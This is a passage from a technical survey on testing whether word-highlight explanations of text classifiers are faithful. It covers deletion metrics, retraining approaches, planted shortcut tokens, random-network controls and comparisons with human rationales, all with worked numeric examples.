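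Deleting "superb" lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.690. The praise filter's highest score is then 2.8, which comes from "wonderful", so the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Deleting both credited words raises the margin to 2.8 and the probability to 0.943.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
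| superb | 0.690 | 0.041 | 0.953 | −0.222 |
| superb, dull | 0.943 | −0.212 | 0.731 | 0 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.119 | 0.612 | 0.953 | −0.222 |
| superb, wonderful, dull | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.731 | 0 |

The trace, in the second row, has a sufficiency of 0 because "superb" and "dull" alone give exactly the original probability, but its comprehensiveness is negative. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the highlighted words were the reason for the prediction. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, read it as a sign that the attribution may not be faithful. Here, though, the attribution accounts for the whole margin.

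One cause is that the trace includes "dull", which counted against the label, so deleting it helps the label. The other is that "wonderful" takes the place of "superb" when "superb" is deleted, so comprehensiveness is only 0.041 even with "dull" left out of the highlight. Highlighting "superb" and "wonderful" together gets the best score in the table, although "wonderful" contributed nothing to this prediction.

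Averaging comprehensiveness over highlights of different lengths doesn't help. Ranking the three words by the size of their credit puts "superb" first, "dull" second and "wonderful" third. Deleting the top word, then the top two, then all three gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.02. Moving "wonderful" up to second place raises the average to 0.29.

A deletion test measures how the prediction changes when the words are removed, while a trace describes what the network computed with them there. Deletion is useful for finding out how to change the label, and here it shows that removing "superb" has very little effect. The trace explains where the 0.731 came from. A low comprehensiveness score is a good reason to doubt a highlight only if the highlight is meant to show that the label depended on those words, and the trace is not meant to show that.

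### Texts unlike anything in training

The network in this example handles "a film with a cast and a plot" as easily as a complete review, because its filters score each word separately and neutral words score zero. Its results therefore don't depend on how it responds to strange input. A BERT classifier's results might, because it trains on whole texts, and a review with half its words missing may be unlike any of them.

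The usual worry is that when deleting words lowers the probability, nobody can tell whether the cause was the loss of evidence or the odd wording. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this argument strong enough. They say that for a single trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. A classifier trained on shortened texts might have reacted differently, but it would be a different classifier.

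Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a highlight to show how the classifier learned to use words as evidence. But for texts unlike the training data, the classifier's output depends heavily on things that nobody meant the explanation to show, such as the random numbers from which training started. They call this social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because the explanation conveys something other than what its readers think.

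Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word's importance is how much the predicted probability falls when the word is replaced with BERT's blank token, which never occurs in the dictionary. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the blank 0.30 and the other gives it 0.80. The importance of "superb" is then 0.65 in the first run and 0.15 in the second. The two models may have learned the same thing about "superb" and differ only in their arbitrary response to the blank, about which the training data gave them no information.

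### Removing words more gently

One response is to look for a way of removing words that disturbs the classifier less. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- cutting the words out and closing the gap, as the ERASER scores do;
- replacing each word with the blank token;
- replacing each word's embedding with zeros;
- leaving the words in place but blocking the attention of all other positions to them;
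- having a language model fill the gaps, and combining the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings.

They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SST-2 (film-review sentences) and SNLI (pairs of sentences). They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words and measured accuracy. Some of the loss is unavoidable because the words carried information. But every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy between methods must come from how each one removed them.

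The blank token and blocked attention did best. With BERT on film-review sentences, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points less accurate than the blank token. With RoBERTa on the same sentences, cutting the words out was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with a language model was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, even though it should give the most natural texts, possibly because a plausible filling can bring in new evidence. If the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "boring", the classifier receives an ordinary text with the opposite sentiment.

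This comparison helps anyone who has to test a classifier as it stands, because they can choose a better removal method without changing the classifier. It also means two published comprehensiveness scores may differ only because one team cut words out and the other blanked them. But even the best of these methods gives the classifier a kind of text it was not trained on.

### Retraining after the deletion

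Another response is to delete the supposedly important words from the training texts as well and train a new classifier on what remains, so that shortened texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. This is the idea behind ROAR, a method first used on image classifiers. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted words carried information that the rest of the text couldn't replace. DeYoung and colleagues describe their averaged scores as conceptually similar to ROAR, except that they reuse the existing classifier instead of training a new one for each share of deleted words.

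Hase and colleagues point out, however, that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations at once, so it can't show whether the highlight on one particular review is faithful. Retraining also means that ROAR measures how well a new classifier does without the deleted words, and the new classifier may find other evidence. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" nearly always occurred together in the training reviews, and a network had learned to use only "superb". Deleting "superb" everywhere and retraining would produce a network that used "wonderful" and was almost as accurate. The small fall in accuracy would suggest that "superb" was unimportant, although the original network had relied on it completely. A sharp fall is therefore better evidence that the deleted words mattered than a small fall is that they didn't.

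A related method, EVAL-X, trains one separate model on shortened texts and uses it to evaluate the explanations. This avoids repeated retraining, but Hase and colleagues object that the separate model may not use words in the same way as the classifier being explained.

### Training the classifier on shortened texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to change the classifier itself so that the deletion test is fair to it. In their counterfactual training, each text in a batch appears twice, once whole and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its words, with the same label both times. They choose the words at random because running an explanation method at every training step would take far too long. Both copies train the classifier that makes the predictions, so researchers can test the highlights on a single text without a second model.

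Accuracy on whole texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on shortened texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the method used to remove the words hardly mattered any more.

The training also changed the scores considerably. The next table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for highlights from LIME and from a search method described below.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, counterfactual training | Search, ordinary training | Search, counterfactual training |
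|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Comprehensiveness fell in every case, often by around a third. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to drive a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 with texts it has never trained on, so ordinary training makes highlights look better than they are. They warn that seeming easier to explain is not a good reason to prefer the ordinary classifier.

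That explanation is likely, but there is another. A classifier trained to predict the label from random fragments should learn to use whatever evidence is left, as the "superb film" network does with "wonderful". Deleting a few words would then matter less, and comprehensiveness would fall because the classifier really depended less on any one of them. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the scores of the two kinds of classifier are not comparable, and a developer who adopts this training has to use the new classifier for the predictions too. Testing highlights on the new classifier while the old one makes the predictions would be open to the same objection as EVAL-X.

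Hase and colleagues also concede that, although the data now affect how the classifier treats fragments, the random starting point may still affect it.

### Searching for the highest score

If deletion scores determine how good a highlight is, one could search directly for the words that score best instead of using an explanation method. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the classifier per text. The simplest search tried random sets of words and kept the best-scoring set. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

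Their own method, parallel local search, is the search used in the table above. It starts from ten random sets. At each step it tries a similar set that it hasn't tried before and keeps the new set if the score improves. It was the only method that consistently beat random search, with gains of up to 17 points on comprehensiveness.

The results on SNLI show that a good sufficiency score can mean little. With ordinary training, random search found fragments with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, so the classifier was slightly more confident about them than about the full texts. After counterfactual training, the same search did worse, averaging 15.4 points. Apparently, some fragment could push the ordinary classifier's confidence close to 1 whether or not it contained the evidence the classifier used for the full text.

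A highlight found by searching for a high score shows that these words alone keep the probability high, which anyone can verify by running the classifier on them. But the score is not independent evidence for anything else, because the words were chosen to produce it. Hase and colleagues accept optimising the scores once the classifier has trained on fragments. That seems right if users understand the highlight as showing what happens when words are deleted, but less so if they take it as an account of how the classifier processed the full text.

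### Training on the measures

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared measures by how often they gave a faithful explanation a better score than a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did well against four other measures, and they take little computation. Tropeano and colleagues cite the study as their reason for choosing these two.

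Doing better than random is a modest requirement, though. In the "superb film" review, comprehensiveness meets it by scoring "superb" at 0.041 and a neutral word such as "film" at 0. But it also scores "superb" and "wonderful" far higher than the two words that the network actually used.

Tropeano and colleagues applied the measures to five openly available language models with four to eight billion parameters. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each model to reduce the computation it needs, then explained its answers with LIME and a version of SHAP. Accuracy often held up while the faithfulness scores got worse or fluctuated. They recommend that developers check explanations as well as accuracy after shrinking a model. The advice is sensible, but the scores depend on both the model and the explanation method. Removing a layer could affect the scores by changing how the model reacts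 to texts with missing words, even if LIME described the model as well as before.

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, went further and made the measures part of training. Their system has a classifier and an extractor, a network that gives each token an importance score. Training minimises

L_task + α_f · L_faith + α_p · L_plaus

The first term penalises wrong labels. L_faith penalises poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the extractor's top tokens, and L_plaus penalises differences between the extractor's scores and words that people have marked. The weights α_f and α_p set how much the second and third terms count. The extractor can be a separate language model or share most of its layers with the classifier. After training, it needs only one run per text, whereas methods that delete tokens one at a time need a run for each token.

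On five datasets, the best version beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9 per cent on a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. Because the score combines all three, it doesn't show how much faithfulness alone improved.

The difficulty with the basic design is that L_faith adjusts the classifier, while L_plaus adjusts the extractor. The extractor learns to mark the words that people would mark, and the classifier learns to be less confident when those words are deleted. The classifier may come to depend on those words, as intended. The highlight would then be accurate for the new classifier, much as the conversion by Wang and colleagues produced a transformer that was easier to explain.

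The classifier could improve its scores without using the highlighted words any differently. For example, it might learn to recognise how much of a text is missing, and give a probability of 0.95 to whole reviews, 0.50 to reviews with a few words missing and 0.95 to reviews with almost every word missing. Every short highlight would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0, even one containing only "the" and "of". The extractor would appear faithful, but the scores would not show whether the classifier relied on the highlighted words.

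The invented case is extreme, and no result in the paper's description of its method shows that UNIREX classifiers behave like this. But the high scores that Hase and colleagues found on ordinary classifiers show that odd reactions to shortened texts can inflate both measures even when a classifier wasn't trained to score well on them. A developer could check for this by scoring random highlights of the same length on the trained classifier. If they also score well, the training has taught the classifier to respond to deletion itself. A better safeguard is to test with a measure that wasn't used in training.

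### When measures put the same explanations in opposite order

A second measure used as a check may disagree with the first for good reasons. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four features, which can be thought of as four words. The classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when all four words are present. The probability is 0.05 with only the first and second words, 0.30 with only the third and fourth, 0.35 with only the second and third, and 0.25 with only the first and fourth.

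They compare three attributions, each with a different top two words, on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. To compute infidelity here, they delete one word at a time and average the squared difference between each word's attribution and the actual fall in the score. The table shows the results on the probability scale.

| Attribution | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
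|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single word, but its top two words are almost useless on their own. Keeping only B's top two words preserves the most of the original probability. Deleting C's top two words lowers the probability the most, to 0.05, because only the first and second words remain.

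The measures disagree in this example even though each is calculated exactly and adding a word never lowers the score, so noise and unfamiliar texts aren't the cause. Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight published measures and found that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the meaning of "faithful" doesn't determine these choices and that more precise measurement can't settle them.

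They instead choose how to delete a factor based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. For such a notice, deleting a factor means replacing the applicant's value with that of a reference profile, and the choice of profile can change the reasons given. Suppose an applicant has a three-year credit history, which is typical of people who only just qualify, while the strongest applicants have fifteen years. The short history looks like a reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with the strongest applicants, but not when compared with people who only just qualified.

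In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a profile that was better than most on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues favour one near the line between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. The regulation's official interpretation also supports this choice, since one of its two examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants, so the lender still has some choice of comparison.

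The use of the notice doesn't settle everything. Take the applicant from the opening section, for whom a short history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the logit for default, while a delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The total is 9.5. One can apply the two deletion tests to a notice with room for two reasons, using the logit in place of the probability:

| Reasons in the notice | Fall when both are corrected | Shortfall when only these remain |
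|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Credit use, delinquency | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The first column corresponds to comprehensiveness. The second notice scores better on it because correcting the credit-use entry removes the whole joint effect. The first notice scores better on sufficiency, which corresponds to the second column and where lower is better. Credit use adds nothing when the history is also set to its reference value, so the second notice keeps only the 3 from the delinquency.

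The first column is more useful to an applicant looking for a mistake in the file. But correcting one factor at a time can also be misleading. Shanklin and colleagues point to a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so a test of single corrections would credit neither, just as deleting "superb" does little while "wonderful" remains. They don't offer a rule that covers both cases, but they ask evaluators to report which measure they chose and why, so that others can dispute the choice and the reasons.

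## Tests where the right answer is planted

Deletion scores compare highlights with one another, but nobody knows what the correct highlight is. To address this, researchers can give a classifier a cue whose effect on the label they control, then check whether the highlight falls on it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for developers who suspect that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data and may fail elsewhere. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

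A highlight should expose this, but the methods give conflicting scores. In one film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood", one method scored that token highest and two others scored it lowest.

### Inserting tokens that decide the label

The test has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the shortcut, label the copies as it prescribes, and add them to the original data. Also make a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
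3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data alone.
4. Check that the first classifier gets almost all of the new test texts right, while the second does no better than guessing.
5. Rank the tokens in each of these texts with every explanation method.
6. Measure how close to the top the planted tokens come.

Bastings and colleagues used made-up tokens (here #0 and #1) that didn't occur in the original data. With the single-token shortcut, inserting #0 into "a superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot" makes the label negative, regardless of the review's content. With the token-in-context shortcut, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third made-up token also occurs. With the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens occur and the first one determines the label. For the last two shortcuts, they also inserted one of the made-up tokens into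 some original texts without changing the labels, so the classifier couldn't rely on that token alone.

They tested an LSTM and BERT on film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7 per cent of the planted test texts right, and those trained on the original data got 50 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points. The results were very similar in a further check where the planted tokens always contradicted the original label.

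### The best method for one model was the worst for another

The table shows the percentage of planted tokens in film-review sentences that each method ranked first, or in the top two when the shortcut used two tokens. The gradient's length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token counted for or against the label. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a score that can be positive or negative. The results for integrated gradients and LIME use one of their better settings for each model.

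| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient times embedding | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 88 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |
| Random order | 6 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – |

On ordered pairs, the best method for the LSTM was the worst for BERT, and vice versa. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each of its layers adds to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it.

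Methods that found a single planted token also didn't always find two. With the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the embedding found every planted token in the single-token test on all three datasets, but only 35 per cent of those in the token-in-context test on full film reviews. Finding both tokens there meant going down the ranking to the 212th token on average, compared with the 161st in a random order. The method probably gave one of the two a negative score, which put it near the bottom.

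Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For ordered pairs in BERT, integrated gradients scored 71 per cent when its baseline was BERT's blank token and 14 per cent when it was the padding token. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead of taking its length lowered the score from 100 to 42 per cent. Other researchers used that average at about the same time and found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. On the token-in-context shortcut, LIME scored 88 per cent when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 62 per cent when it used the blank token. While training on the task, BERT had seen the unknown-word token but not the blank token, so this may be another case of the arbitrary reactions that worried Hase and colleagues.

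Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient's length for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. Their results support this, although each comes from a single training run and the score fell to 87 per cent for the token-in-context shortcut in full film reviews.

### How planted tokens differ from ordinary evidence

Deleting the planted token #0 removes the only evidence for the planted label, so most definitions of importance should agree that #0 is important. In the "superb film" review, by contrast, "wonderful" can support the label even if "superb" is deleted. A method that finds #0 may still explain a review poorly when several words provide overlapping evidence.

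The classifier can also use other words alongside the planted one. Suppose #1 adds 6 to the logit for "positive" and "superb" still adds 3. The label follows #1 in every review, but "superb" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.9975 to 0.9999. The test checks only whether #1 ranks first, so it can't show whether "superb" should rank second.

With two planted tokens, the methods' definitions matter again. A network could implement "both tokens must occur" by taking the smaller of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues' example showed that integrated gradients can give all the credit to the input that sets the minimum. The method would then find only one of the two tokens, despite working as designed. A score near 50 per cent may therefore reflect how a method divides credit. A developer who saw one of the tokens highlighted would still have a useful clue.

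### Stitching texts together

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, had earlier created known answers without artificial tokens. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If the classifier assigned a hybrid to "electronics", the word with the highest score for that class should come from a message about electronics.

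They tested five kinds of network on Yelp reviews and messages from 20 newsgroups. A word picked at random came from the right kind of document about 68 per cent of the time on Yelp and 21 per cent on the newsgroups. The most successful method was LIMSSE, their own version of LIME, which fits a linear formula to the classifier's output on random runs of one to six words. Its top word was right in 83 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and network.

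The gradient's length, which later did so well on BERT, did poorly here. With the LSTM on newsgroup messages, it was right 25 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a randomly chosen word. Poerner and colleagues think this is because it doesn't show whether a word is evidence for a class or against it. A hybrid document contains a lot of both, whereas a planted token is the strongest evidence in its text and can be found without knowing whether it counts for or against the class. The tests also used different networks, so this may not be the whole explanation.

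In their second test, recurrent networks read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The highest score should go to the verb's subject, which can be many words back. LIMSSE chose the subject 62 to 67 per cent of the time, about as often as always choosing the last word before the verb would have found it, because its short samples can't capture long-distance connections. Layer-wise relevance propagation was right 86 to 91 per cent of the time. It passes the logit back through the network and divides it at each step in proportion to the inputs' contributions. Arras and colleagues later built a test of this kind for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.

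The expected answers aren't always correct. A positive review can contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable sign of a plural verb although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore use the scores to compare methods and rely less on their absolute values.

### Answers that must have come from a document

Researchers can run another such test on language models that answer questions from a supplied passage, by supplying one that contradicts what the model has memorised. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it must have used the passage. The paper also covers cases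 where the passage is irrelevant but contains a wrong answer, and cases where two passages give different answers.

The study compared four highlighting methods on five models with up to seven billion parameters. The first method replaces each token in turn with padding and measures the change in the answer's logit. The second is integrated gradients, and the third uses attention weights from the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is the study's own method. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer, then displays that head's attention weights.

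When the model was given one contradictory passage, the five highest scores from token replacement removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty about whether it had used the passage or its memory. MechLight removed 16.5 per cent, and integrated gradients and attention weights each removed only about 9 per cent. Sun and colleagues call this surprising because the last two methods had done well on deletion measures. Integrated gradients was much better at finding the answer, typically ranking the answer token about third in the passage, so it could locate "Ankara" without showing whether the model had relied on the passage.

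When the input contained two long passages, token replacement and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. This remained true when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. Some of the bias may be in the models, but that alone wouldn't explain why the methods favour opposite positions.

MechLight did best overall, though it has an advantage because it uses both candidate answers to select a head. The test for the exact answer token is also stricter than necessary. In long passages, the highlights often fell on names near the answer. A model has to recognise "Newport County" to identify "Ankara" as the answer, so highlighting the club's name may be accurate.

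### Untrained networks as a control

A highlight can also look right for reasons unrelated to what the classifier learned in training. For example, a method that simply favours rare words would highlight "superb" and "dull" in the film review both for a trained classifier and for a network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely apply this control to explanations. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested.

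The proposed test gives an explanation a score, such as the correlation between its attributions and the actual effects of changing the inputs. It then repeats the whole procedure on copies of the network with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely produce an explanation that fits as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

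The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors to see what information those vectors contain. A probe on any layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences much better than guessing. But no probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. Even random layers give different words different vectors, so a probe can still learn which words go with praise.

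For highlights, the paper relies on earlier studies, one of which found that image highlights could still look plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights. This is a good reason to run the control on text classifiers, though it doesn't show how often text highlights would fail.

The untrained-network control shows only whether a sensible-looking highlight is evidence of something the network learned in training. It can't show that a highlight is wrong, because even an untrained max-pooled network computes a logit, and the trace explains that logit exactly.

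*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of these failures to the fact that several explanations can fit the same observations. In its example, two internal units both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping either unit alone reproduces every output, and the two explanations are equally short, so preferring the shortest one doesn't decide between them. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation that omits that unit. Where no such experiment is available, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

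### Planted answers in self-interpretable classifiers

Bastings and colleagues didn't score their LSTM's attention weights, and Poerner and colleagues left out attention and models that select words first. But one of the five networks in the hybrid-document test was a max-pooled convolutional network with a single linear layer after pooling, and the trace is exact for that design.

The trace wasn't among the listed methods, but one of them, multiplying the gradient by the embedding, is equivalent to it. In this network, the gradient of a logit with respect to a word's embedding is the sum of the filter slots that the word occupies in the kept n-grams, each multiplied by its filter's weight. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding therefore gives the sum of the word's weighted slot scores, which is the word's share of the trace. On newsgroup messages, this method's top word was right 89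 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a random word and 90 per cent for the best method.

On Yelp, the same method was right 86 per cent of the time. Using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit raised this to 95 per cent, and the best method reached 96. With two classes,

gradient of p(positive) = p(positive) × p(negative) × gradient of (z_positive − z_negative)

so this version ranks words by their contribution to the margin between the two logits. A word can support a positive label by lowering the negative logit, and a trace of the positive logit alone would miss it. A two-class display should therefore trace the margin.

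Wang and colleagues' test of their B-cos transformers on joined texts, in which the built-in explanation mostly came first, was also of this kind.

Planted tokens would be especially useful for testing classifiers that select words first. A generator could respond to #1 by selecting only a full stop as a code, like those Liu and colleagues studied. The system would pass the accuracy check, but #1 would be missing from the highlight, revealing its hidden influence.

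Some shortcuts can't be used to test a max-pooled network. If #0 and #1 are further apart than the width of a filter, the pooled values don't show which came first. The network then can't learn the ordered-pair rule, so it would fail the accuracy check in step 4, before any highlights are scored.

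## Comparing highlights with human judgement

Researchers know where the highlight should fall when they have planted a token in the text, but not when the text is an ordinary review. For ordinary reviews, many compare the highlight with a human rationale, which is the set of words that people give as the reason for the label.

Annotators often mark rationales while they label a text. Other rationales come from work done for a different purpose. For example, medical researchers who judge whether a clinical trial is reliable record the sentences that support their verdict. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses news sentences in which people had already tagged names. The classifier had to decide whether a sentence mentioned a person, and the tagged name served as the rationale.

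### Scoring the overlap

As in the test on learners' mistakes, precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's words that the highlight includes. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (words in both) / (words highlighted + words people marked)

A ten-word version of the earlier review reads "superb film with a wonderful cast and a dull plot". An annotator might mark "superb", "wonderful" and "cast" as the reasons for a positive label. In the max-pooled network from earlier, the exact trace consists of "superb" and "dull".

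| Highlight | Words in both | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, dull (the trace) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| superb, wonderful | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| all ten words | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The trace scores worst, even below a highlight of the whole review. The highlight that scores best contains "wonderful", a word that contributed nothing to the prediction.

Token F1 is a usable but rough stand-in for asking people how plausible a highlight is. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked three bilingual raters per language how convincing they found language models' explanations. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with token F1.

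Agreement with human annotators isn't evidence that a highlight is faithful, because annotators mark what justifies the label and know nothing about the classifier. If a classifier relies on exclamation marks and annotators mark only words, a faithful highlight gets an F1 of zero. A developer looking for such faults needs highlights that can differ from the annotators'.

F1 also depends on how much of the text people mark. In the datasets Kamp and colleagues used, human rationales cover 46 per cent of the tokens in film-review sentences and 19 per cent in the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. If every text had those shares, highlighting every token would give an F1 of 0.63 on the film reviews and 0.32 on HateXplain.

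### Training on people's highlights

If people can point to the evidence, a classifier might learn better from being shown it. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) were the first to try this with a neural text classifier, in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. A network like Kim's turns each sentence j into a vector x_j. From the human rationales, it learns to estimate the probability that the sentence is a reason for a positive label, a reason for a negative label, or neither. The vector for the whole document is then

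x_doc = Σ_j x_j × max(p_j(positive), p_j(negative))

so sentences that resemble rationales count for more. A final softmax layer classifies the document from this vector.

They tested the network on 1,800 film reviews and four sets of articles about clinical trials, where it had to judge, for example, whether the researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. They report that it beat all the alternatives on all five datasets. One alternative was a similar network with attention, which had to learn from the document labels alone which sentences mattered.

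Zhang and colleagues also say that the sentences with the highest probabilities are, by construction, the ones the model relied on most. This claim has the same flaw as reading attention weights alone, because a sentence's contribution also depends on its vector.

Later results are less encouraging. Kamp and colleagues trained four transformers of 110 to 160 million parameters with an extra loss that pushes the last layer's attention weights towards the human marks. Across 14 tasks built from six datasets, this loss raised the average F1 for the labels in 27 of the 56 combinations of task and model. BERT and GPT-Neo each improved in six tasks, but the gains were consistent across training runs in five of BERT's tasks and in none of GPT-Neo's.

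BERT improved most clearly at deciding whether a sentence contained an argument. Its F1 rose by 14 per cent on topics absent from the training data, but by only 1 per cent on familiar topics. Classifiers for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, so the marks may have directed BERT towards wording that also signals an argument on other topics. The other three models showed no such gain on new topics.

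### Cancer reports marked by specialists

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with experts' rationales in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* Their classifiers assigned each pathology report to one of 69 primary sites, the parts of the body where a cancer began.

The rationales came from routine quality control at cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. Software had already coded the reports, and specialists reviewed about 10 per cent of its results. When they disagreed with the software's first choice of diagnosis, they entered the correct one and highlighted the passage that supported it. This gave 99,125 usable rationales from 89,718 reports. The average rationale was 14 words long and covered about 4 per cent of its report. Metzner and colleagues acknowledge a sampling bias, because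 the specialists highlighted passages only in reports where they had corrected the software.

They used a transformer pre-trained on medical text, in a basic version and a version with an extra attention layer. They added each rationale to the 87,252 training reports as a separate short text, labelled with that report's site. As a control, they added the same number of new reports instead. The table shows percentages on 22,012 test reports. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all sites equally, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common one.

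| Added to the training reports | Basic, accuracy | Basic, macro F1 | Extra attention, accuracy | Extra attention, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8 | 57.1 | 90.4 | 61.7 |
| 96,679 new reports | 90.3 | 61.1 | 90.8 | 62.5 |

Metzner and colleagues found that adding rationales helped a little, but adding the same number of new reports helped more. They therefore advise anyone who wants accuracy to label more reports instead of marking passages. However, they did not match the hours of work. A new report contains roughly 40 times as much text as a rationale, and a specialist who has just read a report may need little extra time to mark a passage in it. Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that annotators should choose the label and mark the evidence at the same time.

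Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. Adding 100 rationales for each of ten common sites raised the basic version's F1 for thyroid cancer from 0 to 0.226, but adding 1,000 raised it only to 0.089. In the version with extra attention, adding 100 lowered the thyroid F1 from 0.307 to 0.180.

To see whether the explanations improved, the researchers measured how many of the highest-attention words in 2,446 test reports lay inside the passages the specialists had marked. Training on reports and rationales together gave the highest overlap. Training on additional reports gave a similar overlap for one of the model's two attention mechanisms and a lower one for the other. This modest gain in plausibility doesn't show that the classifier relied more on those passages, because attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a classifier uses.

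### Whether experts' marks are sufficient

A classifier trained only on the specialists' passages was right on 80.1 per cent of the test reports. That is high for a classifier given 14 words and choosing among 69 answers, although about 29 per cent of the training reports were about breast cancer. A classifier trained on the reports with those passages deleted was right on 88.1 per cent, almost the same as the 88.5 per cent for complete reports, so other parts of the reports must contain much of the same evidence. As with ROAR, the small fall doesn't show that a classifier trained on complete reports ignored the passages, because a new classifier trained without them can learn to use other evidence.

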